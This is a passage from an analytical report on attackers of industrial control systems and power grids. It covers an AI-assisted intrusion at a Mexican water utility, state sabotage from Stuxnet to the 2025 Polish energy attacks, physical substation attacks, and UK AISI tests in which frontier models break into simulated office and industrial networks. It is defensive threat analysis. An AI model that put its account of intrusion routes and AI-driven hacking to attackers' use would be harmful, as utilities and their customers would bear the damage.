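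Help Net Security compares the Monterrey intrusion with two other cases from a review by the security company Kaspersky. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, contained an error that made it delete itself, and the part meant to alter the treatment process was unfinished. Help Net Security argues that a lack of knowledge has kept such attacks rare, and that a model supplies that knowledge when it recognises an industrial gateway and explains its importance.

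That conclusion goes too far. ZionSiphon's developers already knew which kind of plant they wanted to attack. They lacked working code and perhaps an understanding of the equipment, and a model that points to a gateway provides neither. The intruder at the food plant succeeded because he knew what would happen inside a compressor, which is much closer to the process knowledge an attacker would need at a waterworks.

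### The claim that AI replaced OT knowledge

Dragos says the attacker had "no prior objective in OT targeting", meaning that he had not set out to attack industrial systems. Infosecurity Magazine quotes this sentence correctly, but elsewhere in the same article it says the attackers seemed to have no prior *experience* of targeting OT. Dragos's sentence is about the attacker's plans and doesn't imply that he lacked ability, since a former plant engineer who set out to steal tax records would also have had no prior objective in OT.

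Dragos added to the confusion by describing the attacker's knowledge of OT inconsistently. Its article says that he "did not demonstrate" meaningful knowledge of OT, which fairly describes the files, but its download page says that he "had no meaningful OT knowledge" and that the AI provided it. The attacker let a model do the survey, so he had little occasion to show what he knew, and the files are weak evidence that he was ignorant. In WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the head of another security company says such tools are lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero", but the attacker in this case did not get past a password.

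Neither Gambit nor Dragos compares this attacker with a similar one working without AI, and a single case could not provide one. Their files show that AI did a lot of the work, but not how much of it the attacker could have done with public tools and more time.

Both companies also sell security services and benefit when customers worry about AI. Dragos recommends monitoring inside OT networks and sells a platform for doing so. But it also says that current models provide no novel capabilities specific to industrial systems and that public discussion has sometimes amplified hype. Those statements don't help it sell the platform, so they are more credible than the advertising for the report.

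### More attempts by people who wanted data

Dragos' most useful argument is that a model that points out OT to intruders could lead more of them to try to enter it, because far more intruders know how to attack office networks than OT. In Murray and colleagues' risk formula, this would raise the number of attempts even if the chance of success stayed the same.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of utilities. Without AI, 10 of them try to enter the operational technology (OT), each with a 2 per cent chance of success, so the expected number of entries is 10 × 0.02, or 0.2 a year. AI prompts another 190 to try. They are less committed and have a 0.5 per cent chance each, which adds 190 × 0.005, or 0.95. The total rises to 1.15 entries a year, nearly six times as many, even though no intruder has become better at getting in.

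The result depends on how many intruders follow the suggestion. Monterrey provides one example, a man who followed it briefly. Data thieves may have little interest in pumps. Extortionists might have more, since a utility that fears for its water supply could pay sooner. The extra intrusions would cause physical damage only if the intruders could also control the process once inside.

### Related attacks after February

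Evidence from other security companies makes it less likely that Gambit and Dragos misread their files. Trend Micro reported a campaign against Latin American governments in which AI agents took part from initial entry to data theft. The Japanese edition of its research says the operator used Claude through a command-line tool and appeared to speak Spanish, which fits the intruder at the Mexican utility.

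Unit 42 found related activity between April and June 2026. Its targets included a transport organisation, Mexican federal ministries, and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 discusses this activity alongside Gambit's findings but doesn't say outright that the same attacker was responsible. If he was, his campaign lasted more than six months, which would move him up to Zhang's highest tier for time horizon.

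In one April intrusion, the attackers repeatedly failed to copy sensitive files and went through a series of numbered scripts before finding a workaround, probably with AI help. They ran their own chat interface that let them switch between models from different companies, so losing one account would have been less of a setback. They left this interface open to the internet, where Unit 42 found it. Unit 42 says the attackers lacked operational maturity. It describes the campaign as data theft and reports no attempt to enter the water utilities' operational technology (OT).

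## Sabotage built by states, from Stuxnet to the Ukrainian grid

The intruder at the Monterrey utility gave up after two rounds of password guessing. States trying to sabotage a plant have spent months or years getting in and learning how it works, and several of their attacks still achieved less than the states apparently intended. In this section, "access", "control" and "scale" refer to the target, as in this report's extension of Zhang's taxonomy, except where the text mentions the attacker's own assets.

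The Stuxnet malware, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. The US government blames Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. It also blames a Russian state research institute for Triton, an attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. The most recent case is a set of attacks on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025.

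| Attack | Preparation | Specialised resources | Apparent aim | Actual effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Several years | Centrifuge engineering, unknown software flaws, reportedly centrifuges to test on | Slow enrichment without being noticed | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Months or longer, until discovery |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | A team able to strike three companies at once | Blackout and slow recovery | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
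| Ukraine, 2016 | Months | Malware that could operate grid equipment by itself | Blackout, then probably damage when power returned | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
| Triton, 2017 | Reportedly about three years | Detailed knowledge of one make of safety controller | Unclear, possibly an explosion or toxic release | The plant shut down safely | Two shutdowns, in June and August |
| Poland, 2025 | Up to nine months at one plant, 11 days at another | Hijacked servers and routers, ways to damage several makes of equipment | Destroy data and control equipment | Over 30 sites affected, one turbine stopped, no customers cut off | A short outage at one plant |

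The preparation column mostly shows how long investigators think the attackers were inside the target's systems, so it leaves out much of the time they spent writing tools. The aims are inferred from the attackers' code and behaviour.

### The price of control

The attackers behind Stuxnet seem to have wanted Iran's centrifuges to keep failing without the Iranians knowing why. They had to reach the Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection, know how its model of centrifuge breaks, and show the operators normal readings while the machines were breaking. The malware spread to roughly 100,000 computers but interfered only with equipment that matched the setup at Natanz. The *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type. If so, the attackers had a working replica of part of the plant, which very few groups could buy. Iran replaced about 1,000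 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.

The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 took far less engineering than Stuxnet. The attackers took over operators' screens at three regional electricity companies and used the staff's own controls to open circuit breakers, cutting off power. Someone could learn to do that by watching an operator for a few weeks. The hard part was coordinating the attack, which hit all three companies within about half an hour. The attackers also damaged the equipment that staff would have used to restore power remotely, and jammed a call centre so that customers couldn't report the outage.

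The effort needed to control a target therefore varies greatly. Switching equipment off is easy once an attacker has access, but damaging it in a chosen way, unnoticed, at a plant that is hard to enter has taken a state operation of the kind RAND would rate OC4 or OC5.

### Why several attacks fell short

The malware used in Kyiv in 2016, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, opened the breakers at a substation as planned. Its next stage was meant to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Dragos later argued that the attackers wanted crews to restore power to lines without this protection. The attack on the relays failed because the programmers had implemented the equipment's communication protocols badly. Crews drove to the substation and closed the breakers by hand, as they had in 2015.

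Manual operation limited the harm in both years, but in 2016 it was safe only because the protective relays still worked. If the attack's second stage had disabled them, restoring power quickly by hand might have caused damage. A utility that relies on crews to restore power also needs protection that an intruder can't switch off from the same network used to cause the outage.

The Triton attackers targeted the safety controllers at a Saudi plant, separate computers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. They reached the controllers and tried to load their own code, but a mistake made the controllers detect a fault and stop the plant. Engineers design these systems to shut down when something fails, so an attacker's mistake usually causes lost production. In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security and Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large generator with remote commands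 in a test called Aurora, but they had turned off its protective equipment beforehand.

Protection of this kind may also have stopped an attack on a Swedish thermal power plant in spring 2025. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), Sweden's civil defence minister said the plant's built-in security had defeated an attempted attack on systems that control physical activities. Sweden's security service believes the attackers had links to Russia.

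Attackers can also cause disruption by triggering safety systems. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan used radios and equipment bought online to send a false alarm that set off emergency braking on four high-speed trains, stopping them for 48 minutes. He needed no skill in driving trains because the railway's own procedures stopped them in response to the alarm, though those procedures also limited the effect to a delay.

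### The Polish attacks of December 2025

The attacks in Poland came during snowstorms and low temperatures. They hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compares the attacks to arson.

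At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that let the grid operator supervise each site remotely. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity because those controllers didn't run the generation. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk. It also reported that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

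Security software protected the large heat and power plant by blocking the "wiper", a program that destroys data. Intruders had explored the plant's network between March and July and again late in the year, particularly its industrial systems. Investigators couldn't fully confirm that the two sets of intruders were the same.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, describes a smaller plant, supplying heat to 50,000 residents, where the attackers did stop machinery. They entered the plant from a wind farm over a private mobile data network that the grid operator ran for its equipment, a route CERT Polska had never seen attackers use. After exploring for a week, they halted several controllers on the morning of the 29th and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system stopped.

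The staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. They started at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. Backups worked well because the attackers had only stopped the controllers. Backups would have helped much less if the attackers had wrecked the turbine.

The plant's managers first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance that day, and they reported the stoppage only for information. Resetting the controllers had erased their logs. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks, and it took more than three months to work out what had happened. Without those attacks, the stoppage might well still be blamed on the contractor, so public lists of sabotage probably miss some similar cases.

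### Fast16, ZionSiphon and a food plant

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) calls many recent attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". It also covers three cases that differ enormously in how much the attackers knew.

Researchers at SentinelLabs found fast16, a sabotage program with components from 2005, about five years before Stuxnet became public. It spread through office networks and targeted engineering simulations, including ones that model explosions, rather than machinery. It introduced small errors that would have given engineers plausible but wrong results. Analysts at Symantec found that parts of it became active only when a simulation showed a very dense material, such as uranium, being compressed as in a nuclear weapon. Its developers must have understood weapons physics as well as software. They kept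 adding support for new versions of the simulation software, which leads Kaspersky ICS CERT to think fast16 was used in practice, although this evidence is only indirect.

ZionSiphon, malware written for Israeli water plants, deleted itself by mistake when its check that it was in Israel failed. The sabotage routine that was meant to run after the check was unfinished and only added a block of text to a settings file. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) also found that the malware runs on Windows but can't activate where its developers intended. The report's title suggests ZionSiphon may have been a first attempt, a psychological operation or both. If the developers mainly wanted to frighten people, the unfinished code is weak evidence of what they could have built.

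The intruder who destroyed the compressors at the Israeli food producer also wiped a refrigeration controller's configuration, according to Profero, the security company that handled the response. Restoring the configuration took several days. The replacement compressors didn't match the old ones, so engineers had to rework much of the system and refill it, which took most of a week. In a separate case, the same group changed a refrigeration system's operating limits and alarms, and the product could have been saved only if staff noticed the problem themselves.

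### Whether process knowledge separates the tiers

Help Net Security argues that a lack of knowledge has kept such attacks rare. This argument assumes that access is common and that sending a command to a controller is easy.

The Polish case supports the assumption about access. The attackers had administrator access at site after site and used it to break communications equipment, which requires little understanding of how electricity is generated. ZionSiphon is weaker support for the argument because it failed on an ordinary programming error, which a careful programmer who knew nothing about water treatment would have caught. Industroyer and Triton also failed on coding errors, though their developers knew a great deal about the equipment. Their tools were unreliable, and reliability usually comes from testing on real equipment. The reported test centrifuges may therefore have mattered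 as much to Stuxnet as the engineers did.

Profero describes no elaborate malware for the food plant's refrigeration system, and the attacker seems to have used the controller's own functions. Yet the damage to that one site was worse than anything the Polish attackers achieved. This fits the claim that knowledge decides what happens to a machine, but it undermines the claim that knowledge separates the tiers, because many people know the trade involved. A single refrigeration engineer could have supplied that knowledge to a state agency, a criminal gang or four friends. Most plants don't take rare knowledge to run, though fast16 does point to a state because knowledge of nuclear weapons design is rare.

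The tier of the attacker at the food plant is uncertain. Profero calls the group responsible, Cyber Isnaad Front, an Iranian state-directed persona. The group used modest tools, but it may have had substantial backing, and a state could have lent it an engineer.

Some targets require even less knowledge to attack. An Israeli supermarket lost all its produce when intruders compromised its refrigeration, according to an expert from the security company Claroty quoted by CTech. NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack so far, required no knowledge of industrial processes. Russian military intelligence released it against Ukraine in 2017, and it destroyed data on ordinary computers and spread around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

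So process knowledge predicts the physical effect at a site better than access does, but an attacker's tier is a better guide than process knowledge to which sites he can enter, how well he can rehearse and how many he can attack at once.

This also affects where AI might help attackers. A model that can explain how refrigeration works offers roughly what the food plant's attacker needed. But an attacker can't learn from it how a particular plant differs from the textbook, or use it in place of a bench of real equipment. Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI tools to soon make up for the gap between today's ordinary attackers and the experts of the past, because it believes industrial companies are increasingly bringing their technical problems to public models and so adding knowledge that attackers will exploit. This forecast assumes that what companies type into a model becomes available to other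 users, and much of the general engineering is already in textbooks.

The Polish attacks provide a small piece of evidence about how AI affects the quality of attackers' tools. Judging by the code's style and some nonsensical comments, an AI model probably wrote part of the wiper used against the manufacturer. This may have saved the attackers an hour of programming, but it gave them a worse method of overwriting files. Although the method looks designed to save time, CERT Polska found it significantly slower than overwriting whole files.

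### From one site to many

Stuxnet and Triton each suited one plant, and that is a large part of why such attacks have stayed rare. The total work for an attack on *n* sites is roughly:

total work = *F* + *n* × *c*

Here *F* is the work of building the tools once and *c* is the extra work for each site. Suppose, with invented figures, that tools for one kind of plant take 60 person-months to build and each site takes another 12. One site would then take 72 person-months and fifty would take 660. A more general toolkit might take 120 person-months to build but only one more for each site. It would be wasteful for a single target, which would take 121 person-months instead of 72, but fifty sites would take 170, about a quarter of the 660 needed with the first set of tools.

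Pipedream, also called Incontroller, was a toolkit of the second kind. US agencies and security companies disclosed it in April 2022, before anyone had seen it used. It contained modules for controllers from Schneider Electric and Omron and for a communication standard that many manufacturers share. Dragos thought a state had probably built it. The toolkit reduced the work of communicating with each new target but contained no information about what any particular plant did, so it lowered *c* much more for disruption than for carefully chosen physical damage.

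Uniform equipment lowers *c* without any new malware. Every Polish farm had the same make of firewall, and most had the same make of remote controller. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password can give access to many of them. The attackers had at least partly automated the destruction. Uniformity can also hurt the attacker, because one mistake or one security update can defeat every copy of an attack. In Poland, when the automated damage failed on one device, it didn't continue to the others in that part of the network.

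### A dated estimate of a $100 billion grid attack

In 2015, the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which malware damages 50 generators and brings down the grid in the eastern United States. Half the power returns within three days, and 90 per cent within three weeks. The direct losses in the middle version are about $130 billion, more than ten times the cost of NotPetya.

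In a tentative 2024 threat model based on that scenario, such an attack is extremely difficult. The attackers would have to enter many well-separated systems, defeat the protection on each generator and strike when demand was high and reserves were low. Otherwise operators could probably restore power within a day. The model also covers an easier route, in which limited damage makes operators afraid to switch equipment back on. It concluded that the best AI systems were still far from making a meaningful difference. At the time, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 2.5 per cent of professional-level hacking challenges in the company's own tests.

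That judgement about AI is out of date. By April 2026, a commercial coding agent could solve every challenge in RAND's trial, and in September OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical for cyberattack. These tests differ from the one o1-preview took, so they don't show how fast AI has improved, but they largely refute the claim that AI is far from helping with intrusions. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found that state-aligned groups were also using AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026.

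The number of sites is also a weaker obstacle than it seemed. The attack on Poland hit more than 30 in one day. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of damaging each of 50 generators, the chance of damaging all 50 is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 per cent. But if he prepares attacks on 60, the chance of damaging at least 50 rises to about 97 per cent. The main difficulty is then preparing the ten extra attacks, which AI and uniform equipment both make easier.

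The 90 per cent figure is the implausible part of the threat model. No publicly known attack has destroyed a large generator, and the attempt to disable relays in Kyiv involved only one substation and failed. The Polish sites were mostly small, and the grid could have withstood the loss of all 30 farms. AI has made it easier to get into systems since 2024, but nothing published since then shows that it has made generators easier to break or grids easier to collapse. The threat model is still useful as a list of what an attacker would have to get right.

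### Access without sabotage

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group named by Microsoft, has broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In February 2024, US agencies said the group had kept access to some of these organisations' office networks for at least five years. Its choice of victims and its behaviour didn't fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war. Dragos found that the group had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. It had copied information about operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which is some of the process knowledge it would need for sabotage.

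No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon has sabotaged anything, so a ranking based on past attacks would score it zero, even though it has shown more patience than most of the groups ranked. A state has good reasons to wait, because using its access to a target's systems reveals that access, leads the victim to close it, and may start a war. The record of attacks therefore reflects intent as well as capability, and for the strongest attackers, restraint may explain most of that record.

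A Russian group may have moved from spying to sabotage. CERT Polska linked the servers and routers used in the Polish attacks to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which had long shown interest in energy companies but had never been publicly tied to a destructive attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts connect this group to Russia's Federal Security Service. ESET and Dragos instead blamed Sandworm, according to *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, and CERT Polska couldn't rule out that Sandworm took part. If CERT Polska is right about the group, anyone judging it by its record in November 2025 would have classed it as a spying operation.

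Other cases remain hidden from the public, as Fast16 did for about two decades. In March 2026, Iran's energy minister said a cyberattack by the United States and Israel had damaged water and electricity facilities, according to Insurance Journal's *Iran Wiped 50 Israeli Firms’ Data, Hacked Cameras, Official Says* (2026). Iran rarely admits such damage. This wartime claim needs confirmation, but if it is true, the best-equipped attackers have used capabilities that outsiders can't yet describe.

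This evidence doesn't show that Volt Typhoon could black out a city at short notice. Most of its known access is to office networks, so the group would still have to reach the grid equipment and use it to cut power. It also can't fully rehearse on a live American utility without risking discovery. Sandworm had already blacked out part of Ukraine once before it attacked Kyiv in 2016, yet half of its plan for Kyiv failed on first use.

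## Physical attacks on power grids

Sandworm's 2015 cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off customers for up to six hours. In January 2026, arsonists in Berlin left tens of thousands of households without power for days by burning some cables. The arsonists needed no malware and would have ranked near the bottom of a scale based on computer skill.

The target senses of access, control and scale that this report adds to Zhang's taxonomy have slightly different meanings for physical attacks. Access means getting close enough to the equipment to damage it. Control still means making the process do what the attacker intends, but an attacker who just wants a blackout may only need to break equipment. Scale is still the number of sites or people that one operation affects.

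### Metcalf, Moore County and Berlin

On 16 April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million. Jon Wellinghoff, then chair of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, suspected a trained team. In 2015, an official at the Department of Homeland Security said there was some indication that an insider was involved.

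On 3 December 2022, somebody shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cutting power to about 45,000 customers. Duke Energy said it could not reroute power as it often does after a storm, so customers had to wait for repairs. The state medical examiner later ruled the death of an 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine a homicide. Two years after the attack, investigators had not announced any arrests.

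A fire on a cable bridge started the Berlin outage at about 6 a.m. on 3 January 2026, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf*, a notice from the grid operator Stromnetz Berlin. About 100,000 people lost power, and 74 care homes were affected, including some for the seriously ill. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, calls the outage the city's longest since 1945.

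| Attack | Group size | Customers cut off | Duration | What ended the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | Unknown | No major outage | Repairs took 27 days | Rerouting kept the power on |
| Moore County, 2022 | Unknown | About 45,000 | About four days | Repair and replacement of equipment |
| Berlin, 2026 | Not published, perhaps about four | About 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses | About four days | Rerouting for some, a temporary repair for the rest |

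The estimate of four people for the January attack in Berlin comes from a similar case. dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* reports that police suspect two men and two women of an arson attack in September 2025 that cut power to about 50,000 households in another part of the city. Officials blame left-wing extremists for both attacks. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) reports that investigators have also identified suspects in the January case but have not said how many.

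The harm from a power cut depends on how long it lasts as well as how many customers it affects, since three days without heating in January is much more serious than an hour. At 12.45 p.m. on 6 January, almost 79 hours after the Berlin fire, about 24,700 households still had no power, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supply restored to more households and businesses* (2026). Those households alone had lost about 1.9 million household-hours of electricity. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for no more than six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. Ukrainian crews mainly had to close breakers by hand, whereas the crews in Berlin had to replace a burned connection.

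### Where the hacker scales fail

Zhang's grid can describe the Berlin arsonists, but several of its rows are of little use for this. One row rates skill with AI models, which is irrelevant to setting a fire, and the domain knowledge row leaves out electrical engineering. Four people would fit either of the two lowest tiers for organisation, and no public evidence suggests that they owned more than General assets. RAND's levels fit even less well because they rank skill in information security.

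The scales also omit personal risk. The people who locked American water utilities out of their controllers could work from another country, beyond the reach of local police. An arsonist has to go to the site, leaves evidence there and then has to get away. Willingness to take that risk is partly a matter of intent, but it also limits how many attacks one person can carry out.

The Metcalf attackers damaged a great deal of equipment but caused no major blackout. The Moore County attack cut power to a large part of the county because the local network had no alternative route for the electricity. Even accurate tier ratings of both groups would have predicted these outcomes poorly without knowledge of the two networks.

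### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators instead write a "design basis threat", a description of the adversary that a site must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one for sabotage and another for the theft of material that could go into a weapon. In its public outline of the sabotage threat, the attackers are well trained, willing to kill or die, and able to attack in one group or several, possibly with an insider's help. The outline also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the NRC keeps details such as the number of attackers secret.

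RAND and the Defense Science Board rank many attackers and let a planner choose which ones to defend against. The NRC makes that choice for plant operators, and its choice is legally binding. It does not require them to design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a hostile government. Among the cyber scales, the industrial standard IEC 62443 is closest to the NRC's approach because engineers using it set a security level that each zone of a plant must meet.

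The NRC also tests each nuclear power plant's security at least once every three years. A trained mock force attacks the plant in an exercise, and inspectors watch whether the guards stop it. Neither a RAND level nor a Zhang profile includes such a test, though an evaluator could build one around it.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) design basis threat describes the attackers a nuclear plant must be prepared to defend against. It is useful for thinking about AI because the NRC already assumes these attackers know which equipment matters. If a chatbot teaches this to a weaker group, the group becomes more like the attackers the plant has prepared for. A site that relies on attackers not knowing what to target would lose that protection.

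American regulators define the kind of attacker that nuclear power plants must be able to defend against, but they set no such standard for most grid equipment. After the 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation in California, they required the owners of the most important substations to assess threats and write security plans, but each owner decides which attackers to consider. The United States has just over fifty nuclear power plants and tens of thousands of substations. Armed guards would be far too expensive to justify at most substations, so grid operators rely heavily on rerouting power and making quick repairs.

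### Why one attacker cannot reach many sites

Gaining access can be one of the easiest steps in attacking a substation, whereas it may be the hardest for an intruder trying to enter an isolated control network. In February 2026, a man drove a rented car through the fence of a substation in Nevada and hit electrical equipment, according to an FBI account in HSToday's *FBI and Police Investigate Attempted Attack on Power Substation Near Boulder City*. Police found him dead, apparently by suicide. Authorities in Arizona allege that another man entered a fenced substation in June and caused an explosion and fire. He faces five felony charges, according to Rossmann (2026) in *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*.

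Local damage also requires little control. Unlike the attackers behind Stuxnet, someone who burns a cable doesn't need to know what the control room will see. Choosing the size of the blackout would take far more knowledge, and the Berlin attackers may not have tried. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nach Angriff auf Stromnetz* quotes a letter in which the group claiming responsibility said that its target was the fossil fuel industry and that power cuts were not the aim. If that is true, the attackers didn't intend the main effect of the attack. Berlin's interior senator said the attackers had knowingly accepted that people might come to harm.

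Physical attacks are hard to scale because a person has to go to each site, even though an arsonist has almost nothing to build. With state sabotage tools, most of the work can go into building them, and software can reduce the extra work for each site to almost nothing.

A German case from September 2026 shows how tight that limit can be. Police arrested a 48-year-old man suspected of sabotaging power lines near coal plants in three states. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP 2/Stromnetz* (2026) reports that his notebook listed more than 160 past and possible targets, and that investigators found more than 40 of his devices in North Rhine-Westphalia alone. Prosecutors think he wanted to cause large-scale blackouts, but he stopped only individual generating units at nearby power stations, and the public suffered no harm. Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Anschlägen auf Stromversorgung* (2026) reports that officials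 believe he worked alone and that police traced him through letters claiming the attacks, signed with a name and address.

Few saboteurs are that careless, but repeated visits are risky even for a careful one. If each visit carried an independent 2 per cent chance of arrest, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of completing 160 visits without being arrested would be 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 4 per cent. More people could cover the sites faster, but each recruit might make a mistake or talk to the police.

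Less than a day after the Berlin fire, the grid operator had reconnected about 7,000 households by rerouting power, according to Stromnetz Berlin's *after the fire* (2026). These were only about 15 per cent of the households cut off, so rerouting helped much less than it had at Metcalf. Repairs reconnected the rest. To prolong the outage, an attacker would have to keep returning or damage equipment faster than crews could replace it. The second is more worrying because repairs depend on spare equipment and a limited number of crews. Several attacks at once could exhaust both, even if none of them were especially skilful.

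### The Nebraska study of AI and public maps

In June 2026, Elle Ward, Austin Doctor and Ryan Vilter of the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) at the University of Nebraska at Omaha published a study of how people might use AI to plan such attacks. They examined what actors with different levels of technical expertise could do with free mapping software, public datasets and generative AI. The study appeared on Tearline, a platform for unclassified research sponsored by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

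*Plotting an Attack on Infrastructure Used to Require a Team* (2026), the University of Nebraska at Omaha's announcement of the study, reports that even low-skill users could identify basic features of a facility from free satellite images. When they also used generative AI, they drew more sophisticated conclusions and produced more advanced planning scenarios than the researchers would expect from people without specialised training.

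The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the scoring method, and it mentions no control group. The "users" may have been volunteers, or the researchers may have worked through the tasks themselves while playing attackers of different abilities. NCITE's plan for a related project called for written scenarios and a workshop with experts, which would fit the second possibility, but this study may have worked differently.

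The first finding concerns satellite images, which are useful without AI. The second compares people using AI with what someone "typically" expects of an untrained person. To measure marginal uplift, the researchers would need similar people to attempt the same task with the same maps but no AI, and specialists to grade both sets of plans without knowing which were made with AI. A plan can also look more advanced because a language model writes fluently. A specialist might find that the extra detail was wrong or irrelevant to whether the attack would work.

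The announcement's title goes further than these findings by implying that an attack on infrastructure once required a team, which is wrong as a general rule. In 2013, long before modern chatbots, one man working alone attacked the Arkansas grid several times over about seven weeks and cut off more than 9,000 customers. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. AI may have made planning easier since then.

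Other research by the same centre supports a more modest conclusion. In *Terrorist Exploitation of Geospatial Technologies and Related Threats to Homeland Security*, Doctor, Sin and colleagues (2026) argue that cheap sensors, consumer drones and open mapping tools are steadily lowering the barriers to misuse. Becker, Greenbaum and colleagues (2026) asked twenty experts why violent groups adopt such tools, and the experts pointed to the barriers to adoption and each group's technical capabilities. If they are right, AI will help some attackers more than others even when the tools are free. But these are experts' judgements, and neither work measures how much a chatbot helps an attacker.

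### Which limits information can move

Better information can help an attacker find a target faster and understand what a site does, and it might encourage more people to try. Its largest effect could be to make each attack more likely to cause an outage. The Metcalf attack showed that customers can keep power even when a site is heavily damaged, so an attacker who understood the network better might waste fewer attempts.

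The German suspect had more than 160 targets in a handwritten notebook and still caused no public blackout, which makes it doubtful that a shortage of targets holds such people back. A chatbot could have lengthened the list, but it could not have physically helped him carry out attacks. He may have lacked a good understanding of how the grid would respond, and help with that would matter more. General engineering knowledge is available from a textbook or an AI model, but the current state of a particular network is mostly known only to its operators.

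No public evidence links AI to the Metcalf, Moore County or Berlin attacks. Metcalf came nine years before ChatGPT's release, and the Moore County shootings came three days after it. The clearest documented uses of AI in physical attacks involved other kinds of target. Police said the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the answers contained information already available on the internet. The FBI said a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. Both men set off explosions, but neither case shows that they would have failed without AI.

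A failed plot in Nashville gives a better idea of what AI might replace. In 2024, federal agents arrested a man who allegedly believed he was about to attack an energy facility. NewsNation's *Man charged in plot to attack Nashville power grid* reports that he had researched earlier grid attacks in California and North Carolina and ordered explosives from undercover agents. The attorney general said the FBI had already compromised the plot, according to MCAC's *Man Arrested and Charged with Attempting to Use a Weapon*.

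He researched the history of such attacks by himself but went to other people for materials, and those people worked for the FBI. A plotter who can ask a chatbot questions has fewer reasons to approach a stranger who might report him. That could make some plots harder to detect, even if the chatbot's advice is no better than a library's. This man would still have had to get the explosives from somebody.

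## Tests of AI models on simulated industrial networks

An AI model can write and run the software needed to break into a computer network by itself, so evaluators can tell a model to break into a simulated network and measure how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built two such networks, known as cyber ranges. One imitates a company's office network and the other includes an industrial control system.

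In this section, "access", "control" and "scale" refer to the target, as in this report's extension of Zhang's taxonomy. The exception is access to AI models, which are among the attacker's assets.

### The two ranges

The office range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack that AISI groups into nine milestones. The model must move through the network and steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model uses a standard agent program, the tools of Kali Linux (a free operating system for security testing) and some additional hacking tools. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. That is more text than a model can hold at once, so the software condenses earlier parts of the run as it proceeds.

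*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, estimates that the whole 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's April and May posts give no such estimate for the industrial range, "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the Cooling Tower attack has only seven steps. The number of steps is not a reliable measure of difficulty, because a step can be any size, and models completed the 32-step range before Cooling Tower.

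| Model | The Last Ones, complete runs | Cooling Tower, complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10, with an average of 16 steps | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10, with an average of 22 steps | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in AISI's May post | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, version tested in May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the first GPT-5.5 figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the second, as well as the later Mythos results.

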